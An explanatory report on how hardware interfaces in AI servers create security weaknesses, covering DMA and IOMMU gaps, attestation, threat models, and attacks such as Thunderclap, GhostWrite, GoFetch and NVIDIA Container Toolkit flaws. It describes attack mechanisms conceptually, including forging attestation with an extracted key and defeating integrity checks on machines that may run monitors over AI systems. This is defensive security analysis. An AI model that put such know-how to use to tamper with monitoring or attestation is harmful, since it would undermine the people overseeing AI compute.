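# How new hardware creates security weaknesses at its interfaces, and what this means for AI compute

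## The parts of an AI server and what keeps them apart

An AI server is a computer that does most of its arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips designed for machine-learning calculations. The best known are graphics processors (GPUs); Google's tensor processors (TPUs) do the same job. An accelerator needs a host, which is a general processor (CPU) with its memory and operating system, and it works alongside network cards, drives and a small management computer. Any two of these parts that exchange data or commands do so through a hardware interface, which consists of a connection and the rules that both sides should follow. Attackers can exploit an interface when one side breaks the rules and the other does not notice. This affects how far anyone can rely on such machines to train a model in secret, to run a monitor over another AI system, or to prove to an outsider what they have computed.

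Engineers often write that one component "trusts" another. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a document from the body that sets internet standards, distinguishes trust, which is a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the system. A driver "trusts" a GPU when the driver's designers let it act on what the GPU sends without checking, whether or not the GPU is trustworthy.

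One recent AI server, NVIDIA's DGX B300, holds eight GPUs, two Intel CPUs with 2 terabytes of memory as standard, and two switch chips that join the GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's own fast link. Eight network cards carry traffic to the GPUs of other servers, and two more cards, which have their own processors, handle storage and management traffic. The server also has ten solid-state drives and a management controller. Many of these parts connect over PCIe, the standard link inside servers. The newest designs spread the same kinds of parts over a whole rack. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, for example, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

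### One training step

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, in many small steps. In each step, the accelerators run a batch of examples through the model and calculate the gradients, the corrections to each weight that would reduce the error. They then combine their gradients and use them to update the weights.

The batch arrives from a storage system over the network, or from a drive in the server. The network card or drive writes it straight into host memory while the CPU does something else. This is direct memory access (DMA), and without it the CPU would have to copy every piece of data itself. But DMA also lets a device reach the memory where the operating system keeps its own code and everybody's data. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* page, such access "imposes the greatest risk to the overall system integrity". The host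 relies on the card to write only where the card's driver told it to, and the card relies on the driver to give it the right address.

The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a separate piece of hardware between devices and host memory, can enforce this limit on the card. In its default mode on Linux, according to AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)*, each device gets its own address space, which contains only the memory that software has explicitly opened to it, and an attempt to reach anything else causes an error. Linux assigns devices in groups because two devices behind the same bridge may be able to reach each other without their traffic passing through the IOMMU.

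Next, the training program, which runs in the CPU's unprivileged mode, submits work by calling a library (CUDA, on NVIDIA hardware). The library calls the driver, which runs with the operating system's full privileges. Programs use only virtual addresses, which the CPU translates to physical addresses using page tables that the operating system maintains. Each program has its own table, so two programs can use the same virtual address to reach different memory, and neither can reach a page that its own table does not list.

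NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* sets out how an ordinary transfer then goes:

1. The program gives the library a virtual address and a size.
2. The library checks whether that memory is ready for a transfer, and turns to the driver if it is not.
3. The driver has the operating system translate the range into a list of physical pages and "pin" them, so that they stay where they are.
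4. The driver loads this list into the device's DMA engine, the circuit that does the copying.
5. The library starts the transfer.
6. Afterwards the library releases the pages.

The program has to rely completely on the driver here, because a driver that mixed up two lists would give one user's data to another. The driver should treat the program as entirely untrusted.

The accelerator now fetches the batch over PCIe into its own memory, where a second set of page tables applies. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA GPUs divide privileges. User code runs on the GPU's cores with the lowest privilege and sees only virtual addresses. The driver, which runs on the CPU, allocates GPU memory and sets up the GPU's page tables. The GPU's memory management unit applies those tables at every access, and a small processor on the device, the GPU system processor, starts and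 configures the rest of the GPU. The page tables are stored in GPU memory, in the same kind of memory cells as users' data. Each entry holds a physical page number and two bits that record whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's, so whoever controls a GPU page table can also direct the GPU to host memory. The GPU's management components communicate with the driver by DMA, which exposes the driver to whatever they write.

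The system processor, network cards, drives and management controllers each run their own firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a device. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which proposes chips that could prove how their owners use them, describes two common protections. With secure boot, a device runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Rollback protection makes the device reject firmware versions below a minimum number stored in secure memory, which stops an attacker from reinstalling an old release that has a valid signature and a known flaw. Signed firmware can still contain bugs, because a signature only shows where the firmware came from.

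Once each GPU has its gradients, the GPUs exchange them over NVLink. Each GPU adds the gradients it receives without checking that they are correct. Checking would be hard, because a wrong gradient is still a valid number and adding it causes no error.

The results then go to other servers. In the DGX B300, the network cards connect directly to the GPUs by PCIe, and with NVIDIA's GPUDirect RDMA a card can read GPU memory without going through host memory. NVIDIA's driver pins the GPU memory and gives its addresses to the card's driver. If the program frees that memory early, NVIDIA's driver calls a function in the card's driver, which must drop every reference to the memory. The GPU side therefore relies on the card to stop reading. Pinning can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA advises developers to leave memory pinned after a transfer in case the next one needs it, which also leaves the card's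 access open for longer. NVIDIA also requires operators to switch the IOMMU off or have it pass addresses through unchanged.

The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server that lets staff control the machine remotely, takes no part in any of this but can interfere with all of it. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes it as separate from the operating system and able to work even when the server is shut down. In the DGX B300, the BMC has its own network port and provides a remote screen, keyboard and storage. If most of the power supplies fail, it is the only part that still runs. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warns that attackers can use BMC firmware to control a server remotely "while bypassing traditional security tools", since those tools run on the host and the BMC does not. Large installations give BMCs their own network, separate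 from the back-end network that connects the GPUs and the front-end network that leads to storage and the internet.

### GDDR and HBM

GPUs use two main kinds of memory, and some of the attacks depend on which one a card has. GDDR sits in separate chips around the processor on the card's circuit board. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) is stacked in chips inside the same package as the processor and connected to it by far more wires. Workstation cards use GDDR. NVIDIA's RTX A6000, the card Lin and colleagues used, has GDDR6, and some cloud companies also rent out this card. Data-centre accelerators use HBM. The DGX B300 has HBM3e, according to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, and the NVIDIA Rubin generation has HBM4.

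Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer, a technique that changes bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. They excluded server GPUs with HBM2 and HBM3 because they knew of no demonstration of Rowhammer on them. A successful attack on an A6000 is therefore direct evidence about workstations and cheaper cloud servers, but much weaker evidence about the clusters that train the largest models.

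The host's memory is a third case. It sits on plug-in modules that the DGX B300's owner can add on site, so somebody with access to the machine could insert something else into the sockets.

### What there is to protect

Confidentiality, one of the three headings under which security engineers sort harms, means that only authorised people can read data. For an AI developer, the obvious loss is theft of a model's weights, which gives the thief the model without the cost of training it. In one of their demonstrations, Lin and colleagues read a language model's weights out of GPU memory.

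Integrity means that nobody changes data or code without permission. If an attacker secretly alters some of a model's weights, the file still loads and the model still answers, though perhaps slightly worse or in a way the attacker chose. The developer may spend weeks looking for the fault in the training data. Tampering with the code that runs the model can have the same effects.

Availability means that the system works when its users need it, so a stopped training run is a failure of availability. Training runs often stop without any attacker, so a few extra stops caused by sabotage would be hard to distinguish from ordinary failures. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, in which the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues.

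### How a machine proves what it is running

Page tables and drivers keep programs apart, but the operating system controls both, so whoever controls the operating system can read everything. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is an area protected by the processor itself, so that the host's software can neither read the data inside nor change the data or the code. On servers, this area is often an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, which uses technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA offers a counterpart for its GPUs. The operator can still switch the machine off, so a TEE does little for availability. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry group that promotes TEEs, lists which threats are in scope and which are out of scope. Readers need to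 know which list an attack is on to tell whether a product described as "protected" is meant to stop it.

A customer who sends data to a remote TEE needs evidence that it is real, because anyone can write a program that imitates one. Attestation provides this evidence in a statement, signed by hardware, of what the hardware is and what software it has started. It depends on a root of trust, a component that the user has to trust without proof, with a signing key that the manufacturer vouches for. Birkholz and colleagues describe a device that starts in layers. Code in read-only memory, which cannot easily be altered, runs first and measures the bootloader, typically by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the program changes. The bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel before starting it, so trust in each layer depends on the layer before it.

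A remote party can check the result in four steps:

1. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
2. The machine's protected hardware signs the nonce together with the measurements, using a key that the rest of the machine cannot read.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that key, and checks that the nonce is the one it sent. If both are right, genuine hardware made the signature after the question went out, and nobody is replaying an old answer.
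4. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for the software it expects, and applies its own policy, for example a ban on outdated firmware. If everything fits, the customer can hand over a secret, such as the key that decrypts a model.

The nonce shows only that the signature is recent. The measurements may have been taken at start-up, days earlier, and Birkholz and colleagues note that the machine's state can change immediately after it answers. The procedure also depends on the signing key staying secret. Anyone who extracts the key can sign any measurements they like, so the verifier could receive a valid answer from a machine running something else. This is why, in many uses, even a device's owner must not be able to extract its keys.

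An AI server is harder to attest because it is what Birkholz and colleagues call a composite device. The CPU and each GPU have to produce their own evidence, which one component collects for the verifier. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, judges that the software meant to link attestation to the release of secrets is immature, and concludes that confidential computing alone is not enough to secure an entire system.

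### Three attackers

A threat model states which attackers a defence should withstand and what kinds of access they have. Most of the research on AI servers deals with three kinds of attacker.

The weakest attacker is a user who can only run code on the accelerator, such as a cloud customer or an employee with an ordinary account. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who has no privileges, knows the GPU's model, and runs CUDA code on it in turn with other people's programs. Page tables, the driver and the IOMMU all exist to contain such a user. A machine with a single user is also at risk, because that user may unknowingly run a malicious program that tries to take over the host.

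An operator controls the host's software, from the operating system to the drivers. The operator could be a cloud company, a dishonest administrator, or an outsider who has broken in and gained the same powers. Linux was not designed to resist such an attacker. Reshetova and Bilbao explain in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* that its developers have traditionally worried about hostile user programs and a limited set of outside connections. A confidential virtual machine must also treat the host as hostile, including the devices the host presents to it. The ordinary separation between programs does not protect against an operator, so the TEE has to provide that protection.

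The owner can open the machine, attach probes, swap parts or disturb the power supply. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance to the chip's power. If it is timed to the moment when secure boot checks a signature, it can make an unprotected chip accept unsigned firmware. They consider a company evading regulation or a state evading a treaty, and ask how many machines such an owner would have to tamper with. Stealing a model may require only one, while getting around a limit on chip use could require thousands or even millions. An attack that takes a week of laboratory work per machine is therefore a serious theft risk but of little use for evading the limit, unless the first machine yields a key that also works for the others.

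## Why a new device or feature opens new weaknesses

Every protection in an AI server depends on assumptions about what the other parts will do. A new device or feature can make one of these assumptions false without changing the protection itself. The protection still passes its old tests, because the people who wrote them made the same assumption. This can happen through the five causes below, which often occur together.

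### Five causes

The simplest cause is that one side of an interface acts on data that the other side can now falsify. A driver may accept a length or an address from a device without checking it, which is harmless as long as only a trustworthy device can supply it. Confidential virtual machines made this unsafe across much of Linux at once, because the host that presents the devices became a possible attacker.

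Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, found a small example in an AI accelerator whose design NVIDIA has published. They simulated the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator, including the units that read and write memory. Each 50-bit request contains a 16-bit address, 32 bits of data and two bits for the request type. None of these identifies the sender, so the module cannot reject requests from unauthorised senders. It accepted all 31 test requests and forwarded 30 of them; the other had an address that belongs to no unit. Hasan and colleagues do not claim that anyone can attack a finished product this way, since another component may filter the requests first. The danger arises when an engineer connects the module to something new without that filter.

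Protection also tends to arrive later than the data path it protects, and must then stay compatible with that path. *Performance Analysis of Scientific Computing Workloads on Trusted Execution Environments* (Akram, Giannakou and colleagues, 2020) left out GPUs mainly because nobody yet sold one with a trusted execution environment. By then, programs and network cards already used direct access to GPU memory. A designer who adds protection at that stage can leave the old path open, or block it and lose its speed. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode blocked it, at least as of April 2025, so other companies' devices could not read GPU memory directly. They add that NVIDIA may have to change this to make protected work across several servers efficient. Compatibility is also one reason the CPU and the GPU have separate layers of protection, which software then has to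 join.

Specifications create weaknesses when they leave something undefined, especially the order of events. Suppose a program frees GPU memory while a network card is still reading it, and the specification doesn't define whether the card must stop before another program gets that memory. If one company builds a card that finishes its read and another writes a driver that hands the memory over immediately, both products follow the specification, but together they leak data. Some of the flaws in PCIe encryption also come from gaps in the rules about ordering.

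RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor executes, lets designers choose whether hardware or firmware handles a "misaligned" store, which writes to an address that is not a multiple of the data's size. *RISCover* (Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues, 2025) tested a board called the BeagleV Fire, whose firmware handled these stores incorrectly. When a program stored a zero, memory could end up holding −1, with no error message. The standard does not permit that result, but the choice it left open led to the extra code that contained the mistake. The latest firmware corrects it.

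Designers may also prefer speed to protection. *SIGFuzz* (Rajapaksha, Delshadtehrani and colleagues, 2023) attributes timing side channels, which leak information through how long an operation takes, mainly to processor optimisations. Protection can also slow programs down. Akram and colleagues compared two CPU technologies of the time, Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. SGX guarded memory against reading and tampering, but it covered only 128 megabytes, and unmodified scientific programs ran between 1.2 and 126 times slower, mostly because they did not fit. SEV could encrypt all of a machine's memory without changes to the programs. With well-placed data it slowed them by at most 15%, although the virtual machine that SEV requires made some graph calculations up to four times slower. But SEV at that time had no integrity protection, so a host could tamper with the encrypted memory or put back an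 old copy. A customer who chose the faster technology would therefore have had weaker protection, though AMD later added integrity protection in SEV-SNP.

These problems matter more because they are hard to find and repair quickly. Outsiders usually cannot inspect a commercial chip's design, and an update cannot replace silicon. Intel and AMD can correct some errors through microcode, an updatable layer of instructions inside the processor, but Thomas and colleagues point out that the simpler RISC-V processors lack this option. For accelerators, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that adding a new security component to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of the most advanced AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A small correction might reach the factory sooner than a new component, but the old chips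 would stay in use just as long.

### Counting the pairings

A simple count shows how the work of checking these assumptions grows. With n kinds of component, each kind can pair with n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of possible pairings is

n(n − 1)/2.

Six kinds of component in the DGX B300 (CPUs, GPUs, NVLink switch chips, network cards, drives and the BMC) give 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 possible pairs. A seventh kind, such as the cards with their own processors that handle storage traffic, adds six more, for a total of 21. Each further kind adds more possible pairs than the one before it.

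Fifteen is an upper bound on the links between different kinds of component, because many of them never communicate directly. An NVLink switch, for example, carries traffic between GPUs and doesn't need to exchange data with a drive. The formula leaves out links between components of the same kind, such as two GPUs.

The number of interfaces does not give the number of flaws either. The CPU and the GPU alone interact through the driver's commands, the GPU's page tables and transfers in both directions, and each of these could have several flaws or none. Two interfaces may also depend on the same check, such as the IOMMU, so that one wrong setting exposes both. Hasan and colleagues similarly argue that the threats to a modern chip are hard to list because it combines different kinds of modules, complicated connections and several levels of privilege. A flaw can also be inside a single component,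 which the formula leaves out because it counts only pairs. Two discoveries published in 2024 show how much damage one new feature inside a component can do.

### GhostWrite

RISC-V allows manufacturers to add their own instructions. Michely (2024), in *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU*, reports that no central registry exists for these additions, so two processors may use the same code for different instructions. T-Head, an Alibaba subsidiary, added vector instructions to its C910 and C920 processors before the official version of those instructions was final. Vector instructions apply one operation to many numbers at once. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found that some instructions in the new vector unit ignored memory isolation, a flaw they named GhostWrite.

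A store instruction copies a value from the processor to memory, normally at a virtual address that the processor looks up in the program's page table. Thomas and colleagues found eight newly added vector instructions that skip this lookup and treat the address as a physical one. Any program could therefore write any value anywhere in memory, including over the operating system's code, even though the page tables were correct.

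The flaw also exposes attached devices, because the CPU controls them by writing to certain physical addresses. An IOMMU would not stop such a write, since it checks requests from devices, not from the CPU.

In tests on three boards, the researchers took control of the operating system in less than a second on every attempt. They could also read any part of memory by changing page tables, which took 32 to 94 seconds and worked in all 20 attempts. The attack also worked on machines rented from the cloud company Scaleway and from inside a container, a common way to separate programs on a shared server.

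Thomas and colleagues found GhostWrite by running the same short, partly random programs on processors from several manufacturers and comparing the results. Another T-Head processor, the C906, reported an error where the C910 carried on, and the comparison revealed the flaw in less than a second. T-Head's published source code for the C910 left out the vector unit, so nobody could have found the flaw by reading it. The researchers also ran an established tool on that code for 14 days without finding GhostWrite. They think flaws in manufacturers' own extensions survive because the usual tests cover only official instructions in their valid forms.

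No update can repair the instructions, so the only fix is to disable the vector extension, which Linux does from version 6.14 onward. On the C910, this makes copying memory up to 33% slower and filling it up to 8% slower. A higher figure of 77% applies to the C908, which has a different flaw with the same fix. Thomas and colleagues could not measure the effect on a whole system, because no Linux distribution yet used the vector instructions in its kernel or standard libraries.

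T-Head learned of GhostWrite in February 2024 and Scaleway in April, but when CISPA made the flaw public in August, Michely wrote that no update was available. Scaleway told its customers how to change their own kernels. Tenable's *CVE-2024-44067* (2024), an entry in a database of known flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 8.4 out of 10.

Along with GhostWrite, the researchers announced two instruction sequences that let an ordinary program halt the processor, one on the C906 and one on the C908. They later found a third on the X60, a chip from another manufacturer, SpacemiT. The C906 flaw has no fix because nobody can switch off the extension it uses. The C906's published source code does contain this flaw, so publishing a design is not enough unless somebody tests it. The researchers' 2026 FOSDEM talk, *How Secure Are Commercial RISC-V CPUs?*, reports flaws and strong side channels even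 in simple RISC-V designs.

### GoFetch

GhostWrite was a mistake, but the feature behind GoFetch worked as designed. Processors spend a lot of time waiting for memory, so a circuit called a prefetcher predicts which data a program will need next and loads it into the cache, a small, fast memory. Older prefetchers base their predictions on the addresses the program has already used. Apple's M-series chips added one that also checks the data itself. If a value in memory looks like an address, the prefetcher may load whatever is at that address.

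Programmers of encryption software had long assumed that the hardware would not treat data as an address unless the program did. Programs on the same machine share the cache, so an attacker can measure which data load quickly and work out which addresses another program has used. Careful programmers therefore write "constant-time" code, in which a secret never determines an address or which instructions run next. In *GoFetch*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that the new prefetcher defeats this precaution, because it can turn a secret into an address even when the program never does.

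According to the researchers' *GoFetch* website, the attacker sends the encryption program inputs chosen so that a value resembling an address appears in its calculations only if a guess about part of the key is right. The attacker can then tell from the timing of the cache whether the prefetcher reacted. After a correct guess, the attacker goes on to the next part of the key. The team extracted complete keys on M1 chips from four programs, two of which used newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. They saw the same exploitable behaviour in M2 and M3 chips. An earlier project, Augury, had discovered the prefetcher but described it as reacting in far fewer situations, too few for an attack on real encryption software.

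Software can work around the flaw on some of the chips, although ITPro reported the researchers as saying that it could not be patched. On the M3, software can set a bit that turns the prefetcher off. In April 2024 a developer, Hector Martin, found a similar setting for the M1 and M2, but macOS did not support it then. Programs lose whatever speed the prefetcher gave them while it is off, but the website gives no figure for the loss. Programmers can also mix random values into the inputs so that the attacker no longer controls the calculation. This works only for some kinds of encryption.

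The software projects disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to GBHackers' *GoFetch Side-Channel Attack Impact Apple CPUs*, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, replied that attacks from the same machine fall outside its threat model. The Go programming language's encryption team rated the severity low. The designers of the two newer methods suggested using the processor cores that lack the prefetcher for now, and said the long-term fix has to come from hardware.

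Intel's 13th-generation processors have a similar prefetcher, but the team first judged it safe from the attack they knew at the time because it activates under narrower conditions. In December 2024 the team published new techniques that can leak information through Intel's prefetcher, even when the value it follows is not a valid address.

### When new hardware helps

Some parts of a server, such as the IOMMU, exist to make an assumption unnecessary, so the server with the fewest parts is not necessarily the safest.

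Amazon's Nitro system applies the same idea to a whole cloud server. In older designs, the host's CPU ran both customers' virtual machines and the software for networking, storage and management. A customer who broke into that software might reach other customers' data. Nitro moves these jobs to separate cards with their own processors, and leaves a much smaller program on the host to keep the virtual machines apart. The cards add interfaces and firmware, and customers still have to rely on Amazon for both. But an attacker who controls a virtual machine has far less software on the host to attack.

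A separate root of trust could help in a similar way. Petrie and Aarne propose adding a "guarantee processor", with a design that outsiders can inspect, to check what an accelerator is used for. In their strongest version, it sits in the accelerator's data path, possibly as a modified network card, and does not rely on the accelerator's internals being trustworthy. This is still a proposal, and the new processor could itself receive false data, so its value depends heavily on where it is connected. In another version, it would read GPU memory over PCIe, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker might falsify those readings because they pass through several other components.

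Researchers also keep finding flaws in old hardware. *Fuzzilicon* (2025) reports two previously unknown flaws in Goldmont, an Intel design from 2016, and Thomas and colleagues list several other recent discoveries in mature Intel and AMD processors. These discoveries cannot show whether new designs contain more flaws than old ones, because the flaws found depend on where researchers look, and they have had much longer to study the old designs.

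The causal argument is therefore most useful for deciding where to look for weaknesses. When a server gets a new part, its security team can ask which checks the older parts lack because attackers couldn't reach them before. For example, once GPUs had their own memory, it made sense to ask whether Rowhammer, already known from host memory, would work there too, and on some cards it did. The team should also expect a flaw in silicon to last longer than one in software. But nobody could have used the argument to predict which instructions on the C910 would be faulty, and it isn't a general reason to prefer an old server to a new one.

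## Direct memory access, drivers and management controllers

Before a server can use a device, the operating system has to give the device access to some memory and load a driver for it. If customers run their programs in containers, additional host software has to give the containers access to the device. The management controller can restart the server or replace its firmware. All this code, including the controller's, has high privileges, and developers wrote much of it assuming that devices and users would behave as expected.

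### What the IOMMU leaves open

The IOMMU confines a device to the memory that software has opened to it, but only in whole pages. On most servers the smallest page has 4,096 bytes. Suppose a network card has to send a packet of 1,500 bytes, the usual maximum on Ethernet, and the packet lies within one page. The driver opens that page, so the card can also read

4,096 − 1,500 = 2,596 bytes

that do not belong to the packet. If the packet crosses a page boundary, the driver has to open two pages, and the surplus grows to 8,192 − 1,500 = 6,692 bytes. How much this matters depends on what the operating system keeps there, which could be empty space, part of another packet, or the address of a function that the kernel is about to call.

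A card can also keep its access to memory for too long. When the card has finished with a page, the operating system removes that page from the IOMMU's table. But the IOMMU keeps recent translations in a small cache, and the card can go on using an old entry until software clears it. Clearing is slow, so some systems carry on without waiting, and the card may still have access after the operating system has given the memory to another program.

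Some devices can bypass the IOMMU's check. A PCIe feature called Address Translation Services (ATS) lets a device store translations itself, which saves time. The device then marks its requests as already translated, and the IOMMU lets them through. A malicious device can put this mark on a request for any physical address.

### Thunderclap

Researchers had predicted some of these weaknesses without exploiting them. *Thunderclap* (Markettos, Rothwell and colleagues, 2019) was the first broad demonstration that a malicious device could get past the IOMMU as operating systems actually used it.

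Earlier attack devices tried to read all of memory, and a working IOMMU stopped them. The Thunderclap team instead built a device that behaved like a real network card, using an FPGA (a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure) and a processor running a software model of an Intel card. The victim's operating system recognised the card, loaded the normal driver and began sending it packets. To send them, the driver gave the card the addresses of the memory pages it had opened, and the team's extra code searched the rest of those pages. The team tested nine machines, including one with a server processor, through PCIe slots or Thunderbolt, a fast external port. According to Thunderclap's website, *Modern computers are vulnerable to malicious peripheral devices*, a charger or projector that works normally could carry out the same attacks.

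| System | IOMMU by default | What the team achieved | Response by 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 7, 8.1, 10 Home and Pro | Not used | Access to all memory | IOMMU protection against Thunderbolt devices, on machines sold with Windows 10 version 1803 |
| Windows 10 Enterprise | Used only for an optional security feature | Access to almost all memory outside that feature's protected area | As above |
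| macOS 10.10 to 10.13 | On, with one table for all devices | Reading VPN traffic and taking control of the system | Version 10.12.4 blocked the takeover |
| Linux (Ubuntu 16.04, Fedora 25, Red Hat 7.1) | Off | With the IOMMU on, reading kernel data and VPN traffic; with ATS, access to all memory | Intel's changes switched the IOMMU on and ATS off for Thunderbolt ports |
| FreeBSD 11 and TrueOS 10.3 | Off | With the IOMMU on, making the kernel run a chosen function | Malicious devices were outside the project's threat model |

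On macOS, any memory open to one device was open to all of them, and the system's network buffers stayed open permanently. The team could therefore use a plugged-in device to read traffic from an encrypted VPN connection that used the Mac's own network card, because the Mac decrypted the traffic in those buffers. Some buffers also contained the address of a function that the kernel called when it released the buffer. By changing that address, the team made the kernel start a command line with full control of the machine.

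FreeBSD gave each device its own table, but it stored the same kind of function address beside the packet data, so a similar attack worked. Linux kept those addresses on separate pages, although Markettos and colleagues could not tell whether its developers did this on purpose. Linux separated other data less well. Its buffer for incoming packets filled 2,048 bytes, or half a page, and any part of the kernel could use the other half. In one case that half held a table of functions for rewriting packet addresses, which the card could have altered to divert traffic. The card could also keep a page open by never reporting that it had finished with a packet, and read new data that the kernel put there.

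The ATS attack did not require this searching. Linux enabled ATS for any device that reported support for it, so the team's card reported support and gained unrestricted access to memory. A PCIe setting can block requests marked as translated, but it was off by default. Only two of the test machines, the server and a Dell laptop, supported ATS.

Software updates can close some of these routes, for example by switching off ATS or keeping function addresses away from packet data, but they cannot make the IOMMU protect units of memory smaller than a page. Microsoft confirmed that shared pages remained a concern after its update. An operating system can work around this limit by reserving separate pages for each device's data, or by copying the data into an area that holds nothing else, but both take time or memory. Clearing the IOMMU's cache right after each transfer can cut throughput by up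 to 80% under heavy traffic, according to earlier research cited in the Thunderclap paper.

Accelerators make the trade-off harder. Markettos and colleagues recorded the host memory that a graphics card used and found small blocks scattered over a wide area. They estimated that protecting such memory page by page might take thousands or millions of table entries, while the cache in one IOMMU held 64. Larger pages need fewer entries but expose more memory. If a 1,500-byte packet were stored in a 2-megabyte page, the device could also access the other 2,095,652 bytes.

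The operating systems tested are now old, so we cannot tell from these results which attacks would still work. The updates for Thunderbolt ports also matter little for AI servers, where the GPUs and network cards are inside the case. An attacker there would more likely replace a card's firmware, either before delivery or by breaking into the card later. Breaking in does not always require physical access. In 2017 the researcher Beniamini took over phones' Wi-Fi chips by radio and used them to attack the main operating system. The Android phones he attacked did not use an IOMMU to restrict the chip's memory access. The iPhone did, but he exploited a mistake in the code that handled the chip's messages to change what the IOMMU allowed.

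Lin and colleagues' GPUBreach later attacked NVIDIA's driver in a similar way, through memory that the IOMMU allows the GPU to use. Encrypting the PCIe link would not by itself prevent such attacks, because the malicious device is at one end of the link. Where network cards read GPU memory directly, the IOMMU may offer no protection, because NVIDIA requires operators to disable or bypass it.

The Thunderclap team argued in *Struck by a Thunderbolt* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2019) that the interface between devices and the IOMMU now needs the scrutiny and hardening that developers have long given to system calls, which programs use to request services from the kernel.

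### Passing a GPU to a container

AI developers often run their programs in containers, which have their own files and settings but share the host's kernel. To use an NVIDIA GPU, a container needs the special files through which programs reach the driver, and NVIDIA's libraries in a version that matches the driver in the host's kernel. The person who prepares a container image, the package of files from which a container starts, usually doesn't know which driver the host will have, so software on the host has to add both as the container starts.

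The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives containers access to NVIDIA GPUs. It needs the host's privileges because it changes the container's file system from outside, and it handles files and settings that the container image's author chose. A mistake in the toolkit can therefore let the author of a malicious image take control of the host and access other customers' containers on the same machine.

Wiz, a cloud security company, found such a mistake and reported it to NVIDIA on 1 September 2024, according to Security Affairs' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw could allow access to the underlying host*. The flaw, CVE-2024-0132, is a "time-of-check time-of-use" error, in which the toolkit checked something and used it a moment later, and a specially made container image could change it in between. The container could then reach the host's files and from there take over the host. CERT-EU's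 *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) rates the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10 and dates NVIDIA's advisory to 26 September.

The flaw affected the toolkit's default configuration up to version 1.16.1, and version 1.16.2 fixed it. Wiz estimated that 33% of cloud environments had a vulnerable version, according to BeyondMachines. An attacker would still have to get a malicious image onto one of them, which is easy where a cloud company lets customers bring their own images. On a single-user machine, the attacker would have to persuade the user to run the image.

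The first fix was incomplete. In February 2025 NVIDIA announced CVE-2025-23359, an error of the same type with the same effect. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* links to reports that researchers had found a way around the earlier patch. With the new fix, the toolkit no longer places certain compatibility libraries from the container in the default library path, according to NVIDIA's entry in a vulnerability database, GCVE (2025). Programs that relied on this may need a new setting.

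NVIDIA learned of another flaw, CVE-2025-23266, through Pwn2Own, a hacking competition. The flaw was in the toolkit's hooks, small programs that the host runs while it prepares a container. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) explains that the toolkit did not restrict environment variables before starting a hook. These variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and some determine where it looks for code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, classifies the flaw as an "untrusted search path" and gives it a severity score of 9.0. An attacker could use it to run code of their choice on the host.

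NVIDIA received the report on 5 June 2025 and disclosed the flaw on 17 July. Wiz named it NVIDIAScape, and The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) described it as a severe threat to companies that run AI services for many customers. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on clusters, fix the flaw, according to BeyondMachines. NVIDIA's database entry includes a CISA assessment that lists no known attacks.

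The two toolkit flaws with a score of 9.0 affected different configurations. The toolkit can use the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to describe which devices and files a container should receive. Tenable's *CVE-2024-0132* notes that the 2024 flaw did not affect containers using CDI. But GCVE (2025) shows that in toolkit versions before 1.17.5, the NVIDIAScape flaw affected only containers using CDI. An operator who had moved to CDI to avoid the earlier flaw could therefore have been exposed to the later one.

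Patches close all three flaws if operators install them. But a privileged host program still prepares containers from untrusted images, which made the flaws dangerous in the first place.

### NVIDIA's driver updates in 2026

Even with a perfect toolkit, a program in a container still sends requests to the driver in the host's kernel. A serious error in that driver can give an ordinary user control of the whole machine. NVIDIA regularly publishes lists of such errors with corrected drivers.

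Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's January 2026 list of flaws that could let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. An update in May fixed 14 more, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), NVIDIA scores the worst of these at 8.8 out of 10 for severity. It is a "use-after-free" error in the Linux driver, which keeps using memory after releasing it. If an attacker can put their own data in that memory before the driver uses it again, the driver acts on that data. The attacker needs only an ordinary account, and nobody else has to do anything.

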